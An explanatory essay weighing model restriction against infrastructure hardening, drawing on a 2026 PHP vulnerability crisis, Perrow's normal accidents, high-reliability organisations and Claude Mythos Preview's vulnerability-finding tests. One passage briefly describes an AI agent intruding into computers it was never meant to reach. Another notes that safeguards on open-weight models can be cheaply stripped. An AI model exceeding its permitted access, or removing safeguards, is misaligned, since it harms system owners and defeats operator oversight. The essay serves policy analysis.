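# Whether AI risk lies in capable models or in tightly coupled, brittle infrastructure

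## The question, and the steps from a capable model to harm

On 21 October 2026, governments in Europe and elsewhere took some of their websites offline after researchers working with AI models showed that an attacker could use an old flaw in PHP to take over the servers of websites that run on it. PHP is the programming language behind roughly three quarters of websites whose language is identifiable. AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) lists the Dutch cybersecurity agency, the Internet Archive and the operator of Wikipedia among the organisations that took systems offline until they could repair them.

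Some people place the risk in what AI models can now do. PHP had contained the flaw for more than a decade, but it became an emergency only when models became good enough to help exploit it. People who hold this view, the capability claim, tend to favour model restriction, which means any limit on who may use a capable AI model or on what it will do, such as staged release, vetted access, built-in refusals and export controls. Others place the risk in fragile, interdependent software that a model, a criminal or a mistake can bring down. This view, the infrastructure claim, leads them to favour hardening, which means making software and services harder to break, quicker to repair and less damaging when they fail.

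The October emergency had at least three necessary causes: models able to help work out an attack, a flaw for them to find, and a huge number of servers running the same code. If any one had been missing, the emergency would probably have been a routine repair, so people could argue indefinitely over which was the real cause. Legislators, companies and funders face the narrower question of where more safety effort, such as another million dollars or another year of a good engineer's time, would do the most good. The answer can change from year to year, and it can differ between a company that trains models and a hospital that only runs servers.

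### Software, flaws and repairs

PHP is open-source software, which means anyone may read its code, use it for free and propose changes. A maintainer decides what goes into an open-source project and publishes its releases, and a project often has only a handful of maintainers. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team that handles security for PHP's core as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and resources.

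Many people who rely on PHP never chose it. A shop owner sets up a website with WordPress, a popular publishing program that needs PHP to run. PHP is then a direct dependency of WordPress and an indirect dependency of the shop's site. Drupal, Joomla and Magento, which run many other sites, need PHP too. One flaw in PHP exposes all of these sites, including those whose owners do not know what PHP is. In Greig (2026), *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, a researcher at the security firm Detectify says that many organisations learn of a forgotten PHP server only when an attacker finds it.

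A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method for using it. Years can pass between noticing a flaw and finding an exploit for it. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one of the October flaws in 2024, but nobody found a concrete way to attack through it at the time, and work on a fix stalled.

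A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. It protects only the systems on which someone installs it, and many systems have no patch available. PHP's maintainers no longer update version 8.1 or earlier. According to figures from the internet-scanning firm Censys, cited by AsiaOne, about 1.5 million of 2.6 million hosts reported a version of PHP for which no patch existed. Patches can also be incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported in November that the project had to correct part of its October patch.

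Publishing a patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Greig estimated that most attackers could build an exploit with AI's help in under an hour. This is the reason for coordinated disclosure, in which those who know about a vulnerability keep it secret until a patch is ready, then publish both together. At best, this gives defenders an even start. If word leaks early, as it did with PHP, attackers can start preparing before defenders have a patch to install.

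A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that encode what it learned in training. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and run it outside the developer's control. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that a small team with the weights can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply.

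### The two claims at their strongest

The first argument for the capability claim is that watching the few companies that build the most capable models is easier than repairing millions of vulnerable servers, some of which their owners have forgotten. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* traces the chips that these models need to a handful of manufacturers and the computing power to a small number of cloud providers, and concludes that governments can exert control over that supply chain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the task with keeping fissile material away from terrorists. It proposes that states control where AI chips go, protect research and model weights from theft, and require safeguards in the models.

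This case is stronger because nobody can withdraw a model's weights once a developer publishes them. Just Security observes that the last real chance to decide therefore comes before release. It wants regulators to test models at that point and to have the power to pause a release that crosses a threshold set in advance. A government can loosen an overly strict limit a year later, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The restriction also need not be permanent. If more than half of the PHP hosts in a large survey have no patch available, delaying attackers' access to the best tools by even a few months has some value.

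The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state the infrastructure claim most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that whether a request is harmful depends on context that a model usually lacks. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or get into a company's systems. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief, because the plan that makes the email harmful exists only in the attacker's own program. The model must therefore either refuse honest users or help thieves. Mail filters, browser warnings and limits on what a stolen account can reach work whether or not the model refuses, and they work just as well against an email that a human wrote.

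Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting models creates risks. Defenders lose tools for finding flaws in their own systems. More products come to depend on fewer models, so a weakness in one model becomes a weakness in every product built on it. And a society that has relied on keeping models scarce is poorly prepared when someone steals or leaks one. Their case rests partly on a judgment they made in April 2025, that automated bug-finding tends to favour defenders and that restricting it would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed. The incidents of 2026 are directly relevant to whether it has changed.

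The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. It expects an open equivalent of any restricted model within about a year, and warns that governments may put resources into guarding access that should go to patching. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They call resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, the most neglected part of the defence.

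The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) criticises access limits but grants that they buy time, though less than the policy debate assumes. Nobody who favours restriction defends leaving old flaws in place. The camps still disagree about how long restriction delays attackers, whether defenders use the delay, and whether restricting models and hardening infrastructure draw on the same money and attention. Hardening also has a limited record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience against AI risks as "uneven and largely untested".

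### From a capable model to a failed service

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to harm into five stages: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. They separate measures that change which capabilities exist and who gets them from measures that limit the damage once the capabilities are available. They compare this to the distinction in climate policy between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world. Their scheme covers every kind of AI risk, from election manipulation to cyberattack. For software, the later stages need a finer division because the harm usually passes through a component that many systems share, and a patch may or may not arrive in time.

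| Step | What happens | What restriction does | What hardening does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | Someone has a capable model | Limits who gets it, and protects the weights from theft | Nothing |
| 2. Discovery | The model finds a flaw or builds an exploit | Makes the model refuse, and cuts off users who misuse it | Leaves fewer flaws to find, and helps defenders find them first |
| 3. Shared component | The flaw sits in software on which many systems depend | Nothing | Pays for audits and maintainers, and helps owners learn what they run |
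| 4. Patch | Maintainers write a patch and operators install it | Nothing directly, though a delay at steps 1 and 2 leaves more time | Speeds up writing, testing and installation |
| 5. Spread | A failure reaches services that people need | Nothing | Separates systems, so that one can fail without the others |
| 6. Recovery | The services recover or do not | Nothing | Provides backups, spare capacity and practised repair |

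Hardening can help at five of the six steps and restriction at two, but this count doesn't show which approach is better. A barrier at the access step makes measures at later steps less urgent if it holds, but if it fails, those measures are the only protection left. The choice depends on how much each measure achieves relative to its drawbacks, which for restriction include the useful work that honest users can no longer do.

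Restricting access to a model can also help harden software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave some organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. By late May, Anthropic and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. In its May update, the company said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. This is some evidence that defenders, at least, should put additional effort into patching. It doesn't show how much damage attackers would have done with the same model in the same weeks.

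Events can begin partway down the table. The flaw was in PHP long before any model could find it. A criminal without AI can start at discovery, and a faulty update can start a failure at the spread step without an attacker. How far a failure spreads depends partly on what the sociologist Charles Perrow called tight coupling and interactive complexity. Tight coupling is a lack of slack between the parts of a system, and interactive complexity is the capacity of those parts to affect one another in ways nobody foresaw.

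A model may also be the component that fails. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, write that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than operators are learning to guard against the risks. If a power company or a bank depends on a model for its ordinary work, the model belongs at both the access step and the shared-component step, which makes the two claims harder to separate.

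### Accident, attack and precautionary shutdown

Outages look alike to users, but they have three kinds of cause, and the incidents cited in this debate include all three. In an attack, someone tries to break into a system, damage it or steal from it. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. An engineer might ship a bad update, or two systems that each work properly might interact badly. In a precautionary shutdown, the operator turns off a working service because leaving it on seems more dangerous.

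Most of the outages on 21 October that made the news were precautionary shutdowns. Scribner (2026), in *Black October*, wrote that dozens of websites went down briefly while their owners installed the patch; Greig put the number in the hundreds. Amazon also detected an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the flaws became public. On the 21st it said that attackers were exploiting the flaws broadly, though it could not tell whether the early attempts would have worked on real websites. Nine days later Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

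Shutdowns are awkward evidence for either claim. Each one is a loss of service, so an advocate of restriction can fairly count it as harm from capable models. It is also a defence, so an advocate of hardening can cite it as a system failing in a controlled way. Whether a shutdown prevented more harm than it caused depends on attacks that never took place, which nobody can count. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction.

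AI systems add a case between attack and accident. A model working on a task may break into a computer that its operators never meant it to reach. The computer's owner has suffered an intrusion, but because no person intended it, it is an accident in the sense used above. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a substantial share of near-term cyber risk from AI is of this kind and depends more on how people deploy and contain a model than on what the model can do. Any organisation can do this containment work on its own systems, without owning an advanced model.

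Policy also affects the three kinds differently. Restricting capable models can prevent attacks that need them, and the shutdowns that fear of such attacks would cause, but not a faulty update that no model contributed to. Backups, spare capacity and separation between systems help whatever the cause, though an operator who prepares only for accidents may be unprepared for an attacker who targets the backups first.

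## Normal accidents and high reliability: two theories of hazardous systems

Perrow developed the ideas of interactive complexity and tight coupling to explain the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The President's Commission that investigated the accident blamed everyone involved, but above all the operators. Perrow, who had written a paper for the commission on the organisational side of the accident, disagreed. He thought the nature of such plants made an accident of this kind certain to happen somewhere eventually, and he called it a normal accident. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) extended the argument to chemical plants, ships, aircraft and dams.

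Other researchers answered that some organisations run equally hazardous technology for decades with very few serious accidents, and that one can study how they do it. The dispute bears on hardening. If Perrow is right, extra safeguards on a complex, tightly coupled system achieve less than their designers hope and sometimes do harm, so its owners should simplify it, loosen its coupling or abandon it. If his opponents are right, money, training and good habits can make such a system safe enough to keep.

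### Perrow's two dimensions

One dimension is how parts affect one another. In a linear system, they do so in a familiar sequence, or at least visibly. When a machine on an assembly line jams, people know where the trouble is and which machines will run out of work next. In a complex system, parts also affect one another outside the planned sequence. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a detailed course summary of *Normal Accidents*, says this happens when unrelated parts sit close together, when one component serves several subsystems, or when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. The difference is one of degree. Perrow thought that a system prone to these accidents might have 90 percent linear interactions and a safer one 99 percent.

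The other dimension is coupling. A tightly coupled process can't be delayed, its steps must come in a fixed order, only one method will reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A loosely coupled process allows delays, substitutions and improvised repairs. Perrow charted the two dimensions against each other to get four kinds of system.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
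|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear power plants |
| Loose coupling | The post office, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

A university is complex, but if a professor falls ill, someone else can usually take the class. A dam leaves its operators few alternatives when something goes wrong, though they can generally understand what has happened. Perrow's theory is mainly about the top right cell, where failures combine in ways operators don't understand and spread before they can work out what is happening.

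Perrow distinguished these system accidents from component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence the designers anticipated. System accidents are a small minority of accidents. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow estimated that a tenth described accidents and that 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, however rare, and he compared them to death, which is normal although each person dies only once.

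### Three Mile Island, step by step

The accident began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979 in the non-nuclear part of the plant, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. A mechanical or electrical fault stopped the main pumps that fed water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor core still gives off a great deal of heat after shutdown, so the plant needed its backup pumps. These started, but closed valves blocked the water. Workers had shut the valves during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators, who took eight minutes to discover the mistake.

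Meanwhile, pressure rose in the circuit that cools the core, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that it had shut. Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the light showed only whether the control system had signaled the valve to close. The staff believed the valve was shut while about a third of the circuit's cooling water escaped through it over more than two hours.

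No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators judged the level from a connected tank, the pressuriser, where the water was rising. They feared that the pressuriser would fill completely, which can seriously damage the plant, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. With too little water around it, the core overheated and part of it melted. The two million people living nearby received an average of about one millirem of extra radiation, compared with six from a chest X-ray, and the NRC reports no detectable effect on anyone's health.

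Perrow stresses that each failure was ordinary. Valves stick or are left closed after maintenance, and indicator lights can be misleading. Only the combination was dangerous, and nobody in the control room could see it. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch some off. They cut back the cooling water because they feared overfilling the pressuriser, and some engineers at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, shared that fear. After the accident, the company told operators to keep the water flowing. Some months later this instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the company returned to something close to the old rule.

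### Why safeguards can make things worse

Perrow argues that adding a safeguard, the obvious response to an accident, also adds a part that can fail or interact with the others. His clearest example is the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a safety committee had insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet metal that didn't appear on the blueprints. The coolant tore one piece loose and carried it to where it blocked the flow, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow classified this as a component failure accident, so it doesn't prove his wider theory, but it shows how a safety device can cause an accident.

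Safeguards can also lead people to take more risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had a backup for each rubber seal. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the backup. But the failure of the main seal caused the backup to fail too, so the two seals had never been independent protections.

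Perrow also argued that complexity and tight coupling place conflicting demands on an organisation. In a complex system, operators must be free to act on their own judgment, because no manual covers a combination of failures that its writers didn't foresee. Tight coupling requires them to follow procedures enforced from the centre, because an improvised action in one place immediately affects work elsewhere. No organisation can fully meet both demands, however hard it tries, so Perrow concluded that every nuclear plant would be, in one way or another, "badly run".

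Perrow based his recommendations on how much catastrophe a technology could cause and how expensive the alternatives were. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerated but improved chemical plants and air traffic control. Later he also proposed breaking up large concentrations of hazard. So although his theory locates danger in the structure of systems, it doesn't necessarily favour hardening over restriction. Abandoning a technology, as he wanted for the worst systems, is more drastic than what advocates of model restriction usually propose.

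### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied organisations that would be expected to have many disasters but had very few. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear power plants and the electricity grid. On a carrier, a young and frequently changing crew repeatedly lands jets on a short moving deck among other aircraft, fuel and weapons, with few serious accidents.

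In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five traits, which *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises. Preoccupation with failure means staff study every near miss and treat a long quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. Reluctance to simplify means employing people with different backgrounds, so that an odd reading gets more than one explanation. Sensitivity to operations requires a small group that always knows the system's current state and keeps checking whether known causes explain it. Commitment to resilience means practising for surprises, including how to form a team at short notice and improvise. Under-specification of structures lets whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions, and lets anyone raise an alarm and stop work.

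These researchers had an answer to each of Perrow's main arguments. They answered his doubts about safeguards with examples of redundancy that seemed to work. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them, so one person's slip rarely matters. They answered his dilemma about control by pointing out that the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, even though the navy has a strict chain of command. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that this is possible because leaders set the goals and the safety culture for everyone, and training makes these so familiar that people on the spot can make decisions without working against one another.

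In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a book about nuclear weapons, Scott Sagan summarised the belief behind high reliability theory as the view that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*). This claim is more modest than critics sometimes suggest, because it doesn't require perfect people or an end to accidents.

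### Sagan's near misses

Sagan tested the two theories against the record of US nuclear weapons. The record appears to favour high reliability theory, because no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, but Sagan collected near misses that it leaves out. He also supported Perrow's point about safeguards, arguing that redundancy can add complexity and so undermine the safety it was meant to provide.

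Leveson and colleagues admire the collection of near misses but doubt that it settles the dispute. The facts are consistent both with Perrow's view, that the country was often lucky, and with the opposing view that its defences held every time. Choosing between them would require knowing how many safeguards still worked when each sequence of failures stopped, and whether someone stopped it deliberately or it ended on its own. A clean record is much better evidence of safety if four safeguards remained each time than if only one did and it held by chance. The near misses are at least evidence against inferring, from the absence of a disaster, that one was never close.

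### Objections to both theories

Andrew Hopkins, a safety researcher, is one of Perrow's most persistent critics. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, uses ill-defined concepts and offers little help with policy. Defenders can accept much of the complaint about coverage, since Perrow thought that system accidents were a small fraction of the total. A rare kind of accident can still deserve attention if it includes the worst cases. But that makes Perrow's choice of cases very important, and Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, questioned even the most famous of them.

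Perrow's own account offers some evidence for that doubt. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at about 9 percent of its capacity and suffered no damage. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wanted to warn every plant with similar equipment, but their memo passed between departments for months without a decision, and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island. Perrow says that nobody could have known which warning mattered among the 2,000 or so reports that the regulator then received each year. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues take the opposite view of such disasters, arguing that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. They have the better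 case on Davis-Besse, because the memo described the right valve, the wrong response and the remedy, and so made sense without hindsight.

Perrow's theory is also hard to disprove. A long period without an accident doesn't rule out an eventual one, and if that accident is likely to come only after the plant has closed, its inevitability doesn't matter in practice. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have inferred how complex and tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. They add that many predictions based on his chart are wrong. He classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial flying is remarkably safe. Refineries, chemical plants and mines have long had high accident rates, although he put manufacturing and mining low on the chart. The predictions fail partly because the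 chart leaves out what a system contains. A factory making toxic chemicals can poison a town even if it is no more complicated than one making teddy bears.

In his one dated forecast, made in 1981, Perrow expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants within five years. This is hard to check because he didn't define near accidents. No later accident at a US commercial plant has been as serious as Three Mile Island, and the NRC credits better operator training, instruments, emergency planning and inspection for much of the improvement. Perrow called reforms of this kind useful but minor. Outside the United States, the 1986 Chernobyl accident was more serious than Three Mile Island.

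High-reliability theory also has a problem with its evidence. The researchers chose organisations with good safety records and described what they did. As Leveson and colleagues point out, this can't show that the practices caused the safety, or that they would work elsewhere. The chosen organisations had unusual advantages. Their staff knew almost everything technical about their equipment, which changed slowly. Air traffic control, for example, had stayed essentially the same for thirty years. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can cancel flying in bad weather without much loss, whereas a company selling a product usually has a deadline and competitors.

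Air traffic control may not belong in Perrow's dangerous cell. Its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them and kept aircraft far apart, so that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Loose coupling, which Perrow recommended, therefore deserves much of the credit for its safety. The sailor's right to abort a landing also depends on having space, and because there is usually open sky around the ship, calling off a landing is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing can come dangerously close to another aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Handing a decision to the person on the spot works well when that person has a safe option that harms nobody else. Taking a website offline is often such an option, but shutting down a payment network or a hospital's records often isn't.

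Leveson and colleagues' most basic objection is that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft, was lost in 1999 even though every part met its specification. As its legs unfolded, they produced a brief signal that engineers knew about and considered normal. The software treated the signal as a landing, as designed, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Spare legs, engines or copies of the software would not have saved the lander, because the mistake was in how the parts worked together.

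Supporters of high reliability can reply that hospitals have tried to adopt the practices. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of forum notes that its author calls rough, mentions a hospital report in which serious safety events fell to zero over nine years, though the author found that number hard to believe. *Safety III*, a paper on the systems approach to safety, describes healthcare's overall progress in reducing preventable harm as limited outside a few targeted areas. The practices may well help, but one hospital report is weak evidence that any organisation can copy an aircraft carrier crew.

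Some researchers think the two theories describe different periods in the life of one organisation. Williams and Yampolskiy report an account by Shrivastava and colleagues, in which a well-run organisation slowly drifts away from its written procedures because shortcuts save time and nothing bad happens. People in different departments get used to working separately, so when an emergency requires them to act quickly and together, they no longer know how. High-reliability theory describes how an organisation resists this drift, and Perrow's theory describes what happens in an emergency if it fails to. This account is plausible, and it suggests that managers could measure the gap between the written procedures and what people actually do. But it doesn't support Perrow's stronger claim that good management can't prevent the accident.

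Both theories remain useful more as sets of questions than as laws. Surfing Complexity's *Normal incidents* (2023) says that safety specialists now seldom discuss Perrow's theory, but that the idea of a normal incident is still useful. Leveson and colleagues also treat complexity and coupling as important features of a design, but deny that they make accidents inevitable across a whole industry, because engineers can usually choose how much of each to build in. They rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer removing the hazard, cutting unnecessary complexity and separating the parts. This advice is more useful for hardening software than general optimism or pessimism about accidents.

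### Whether a theory of accidents covers attacks

Perrow defined an accident as unintended, so strictly speaking his theory doesn't cover attacks, but his account of how failures develop can also apply to them. In a normal accident, he writes, "the particular trigger is relatively insignificant; the interaction is significant". A leaking seal may have started the events at Three Mile Island, but if a saboteur had stopped the same pumps, the relief valve would still have stuck and the indicator light would have misled the operators.

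An accident, however, requires several unlikely events to coincide, while an attacker can look for the right combination and cause it. Suppose a service has two independent backups, each of which fails on one day in a hundred. Both will fail together on about one day in ten thousand, which many organisations would accept. But if both run the same software, someone who knows of a flaw in it can disable both whenever they choose, so the one-in-ten-thousand estimate no longer applies.

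In a small machine learning example described by Williams and Yampolskiy, Uesato and colleagues trained an AI system while an adversary chose disturbances to make it fail, instead of adding disturbances at random. The adversary found failures so rare that random testing would almost never have produced them. A system can therefore pass many random tests and still be easy to break for someone who searches for its weaknesses. One of the main reasons capable AI models matter to the argument is that they reduce the effort this search takes.

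An attacker can also change how harm spreads, though less than they can change the odds of an initial failure. Two companies that never deal with each other are about as loosely coupled as possible, but if both run the same program, an attacker can hit them within the same minute. To anyone who depends on both, this will look like a single failure. Unlike a mechanical fault such as a stuck valve, an attacker can also watch how defenders respond and change tactics. But once the first system is down, what fails next depends on the same things as in an accident: which services needed it, how long they can manage without it, and whether anyone can separate them in time.

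High-reliability habits transfer less smoothly. Studying near misses works well for equipment that tends to fail in similar ways, but an attacker who reads the same reports will try something else. Giving authority to people close to the work assumes that they are acting in good faith. But requiring several people to approve a dangerous step may help even more against a dishonest insider than against an honest mistake, if the approvers really check. Attacks are also only part of the problem. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 failures in a public database of AI incidents and found some malicious intent in only eight. People rarely reported break-ins to that database, so the sample is a poor guide to them, but it suggests that a safety programme concerned only with attackers would miss most of what goes wrong with AI in ordinary use.

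### Where the theories place the danger in AI

Dietterich, a computer scientist, places the danger in the organisation that uses an AI system, and in whether its people can catch the system's mistakes. Police in South Wales used face recognition at fifteen public events, where it correctly picked out 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Although 91 percent of the alarms were false, Dietterich thinks the police could use the system safely if officers checked every alarm carefully. An officer wearing the same software in a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to check. He concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't achieve high reliability. The example supports his claim well because the model is the same in both cases. It also implies restricting AI according to the user and the setting instead of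 the model's capability.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, place complexity inside the model and coupling in the connections between systems. Older translation software worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each. A single neural network now does the whole job without those checkpoints. Coupling comes from linking models to one another or to things like credit cards and car brakes. They add two properties to Perrow's pair: availability, because people can obtain a model far more easily than a reactor, and incompleteness, because models work only up to a certain level of accuracy. They judged that AI was not yet tightly coupled, since few systems passed one model's output to another. That judgment has become dated as companies have built AI into their infrastructure. Their remedy of having users confirm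 an action on screen still makes sense because it restores some slack between a model's mistake and its effect.

Perrow would have abandoned the most dangerous technologies, but Bianchi and colleagues say that abandoning AI is not an option. They call for better regulation, more robust models and more care in connecting them. Unlike Perrow's argument, theirs also connects to the claim that AI risk lies in capable models, because those models are widely available. A flawed reactor endangers the people around it, while anyone who can download a capable model can use it against systems on the other side of the world.

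Williams and Yampolskiy ask how adding an AI system changes the risks of the larger system around it. A model that is hard to understand makes the larger system harder to understand, and a tool meant to explain the model can make matters worse if its explanations are wrong. They compare this to two pressure gauges that gave conflicting readings at Three Mile Island. An AI that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to repair than one that gives a convincing but false reason.

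Kroll and colleagues go furthest in shifting attention away from the model. They argue that safety depends on people, incentives, organisations and machines together, and that a model's good test scores can't establish it. One of their examples is a program that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its developers worried about bias, but they used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. American hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, and predicting spending more accurately would not have helped.

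They also reject talk of risk "from AI" where it draws attention away from real systems. This argument is persuasive when applied to a hospital or an airline, which can change its own incentives and procedures. It is much less persuasive when applied to an attacker who uses a model against someone else's server. The attacker has no safety oversight and doesn't want any, and the organisation harmed may not use AI at all. Hardening can still protect the server, but a more capable model in the attacker's hands is a separate reason for concern, which a study of the deploying organisation would miss.

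### What each theory predicts for open-source software

Open-source software can fall into more than one cell of Perrow's chart. Volunteers usually write it in separate projects and at their own pace, so its production is loosely coupled, but the services that run it may be tightly coupled. Perrow described a similar mixture in nuclear power. A disturbance spread quickly inside each plant, but the plants had little contact with one another, so a warning from Ohio didn't reach the operators in Pennsylvania.

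If Perrow was right, the worst incidents should come from features that each work as intended but become dangerous in combination, and they should occur in well-run projects as well as neglected ones. Investigators should find that someone noticed earlier signs but mistook them for something else. Some safety measures should be among the causes, and efforts to deliver repairs faster should create new ways to fail.

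If high-reliability theory is right, projects with enough people to review each other's work, examine near misses and rehearse emergencies should have far fewer serious incidents and recover from them much sooner. Somebody who notices a small oddity and feels free to pursue it should occasionally prevent a disaster. The collapse of a project with one exhausted maintainer would be little help in choosing between the two theories, because both predict it. A well-staffed project that fails through a combination of faults nobody had imagined would be better evidence for Perrow. If people had instead received a clear warning and could easily have acted on it, the critics who blame organisations would have the stronger explanation.

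If capable models mainly reduce the effort of searching for flaws, people should find dangerous ones more often and turn them into attacks sooner, while the resulting failures should spread through much the same shared components and hurried updates as before.

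## What capable models add to finding and exploiting software flaws

To use an unknown flaw, an attacker has to find it, work out an exploit, and usually get through several more barriers before reaching anything worth stealing. A defender also has to find the flaw, then write a patch. AI models improved at all of these tasks in 2026, but unevenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, reaches different verdicts on discovery and exploitation.

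### Finding flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once and gave each a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions, and either wrote a report or concluded that there was no flaw. Another copy discarded reports that were correct but unimportant. Security contractors then checked the most serious ones before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

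The model found zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers, in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50. All thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The total is the fairer figure because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

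The contractors checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Outsiders could check much less, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws by early April and Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will later let anyone confirm that it already had them in April.

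Earlier models could do some of this too. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. This makes it hard to say how much Mythos Preview added, and Epoch AI left the question open. The organisations with early access found far more flaws after April, but Anthropic had also offered them up to $100 million in credits to use the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

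Epoch AI's best counterexample is curl, a widely audited data-transfer tool. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. That may mean the earlier tools were about as good, or that curl has few flaws left for any tool to find. Mozilla, however, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

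AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding and patching vulnerabilities, tested eight small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

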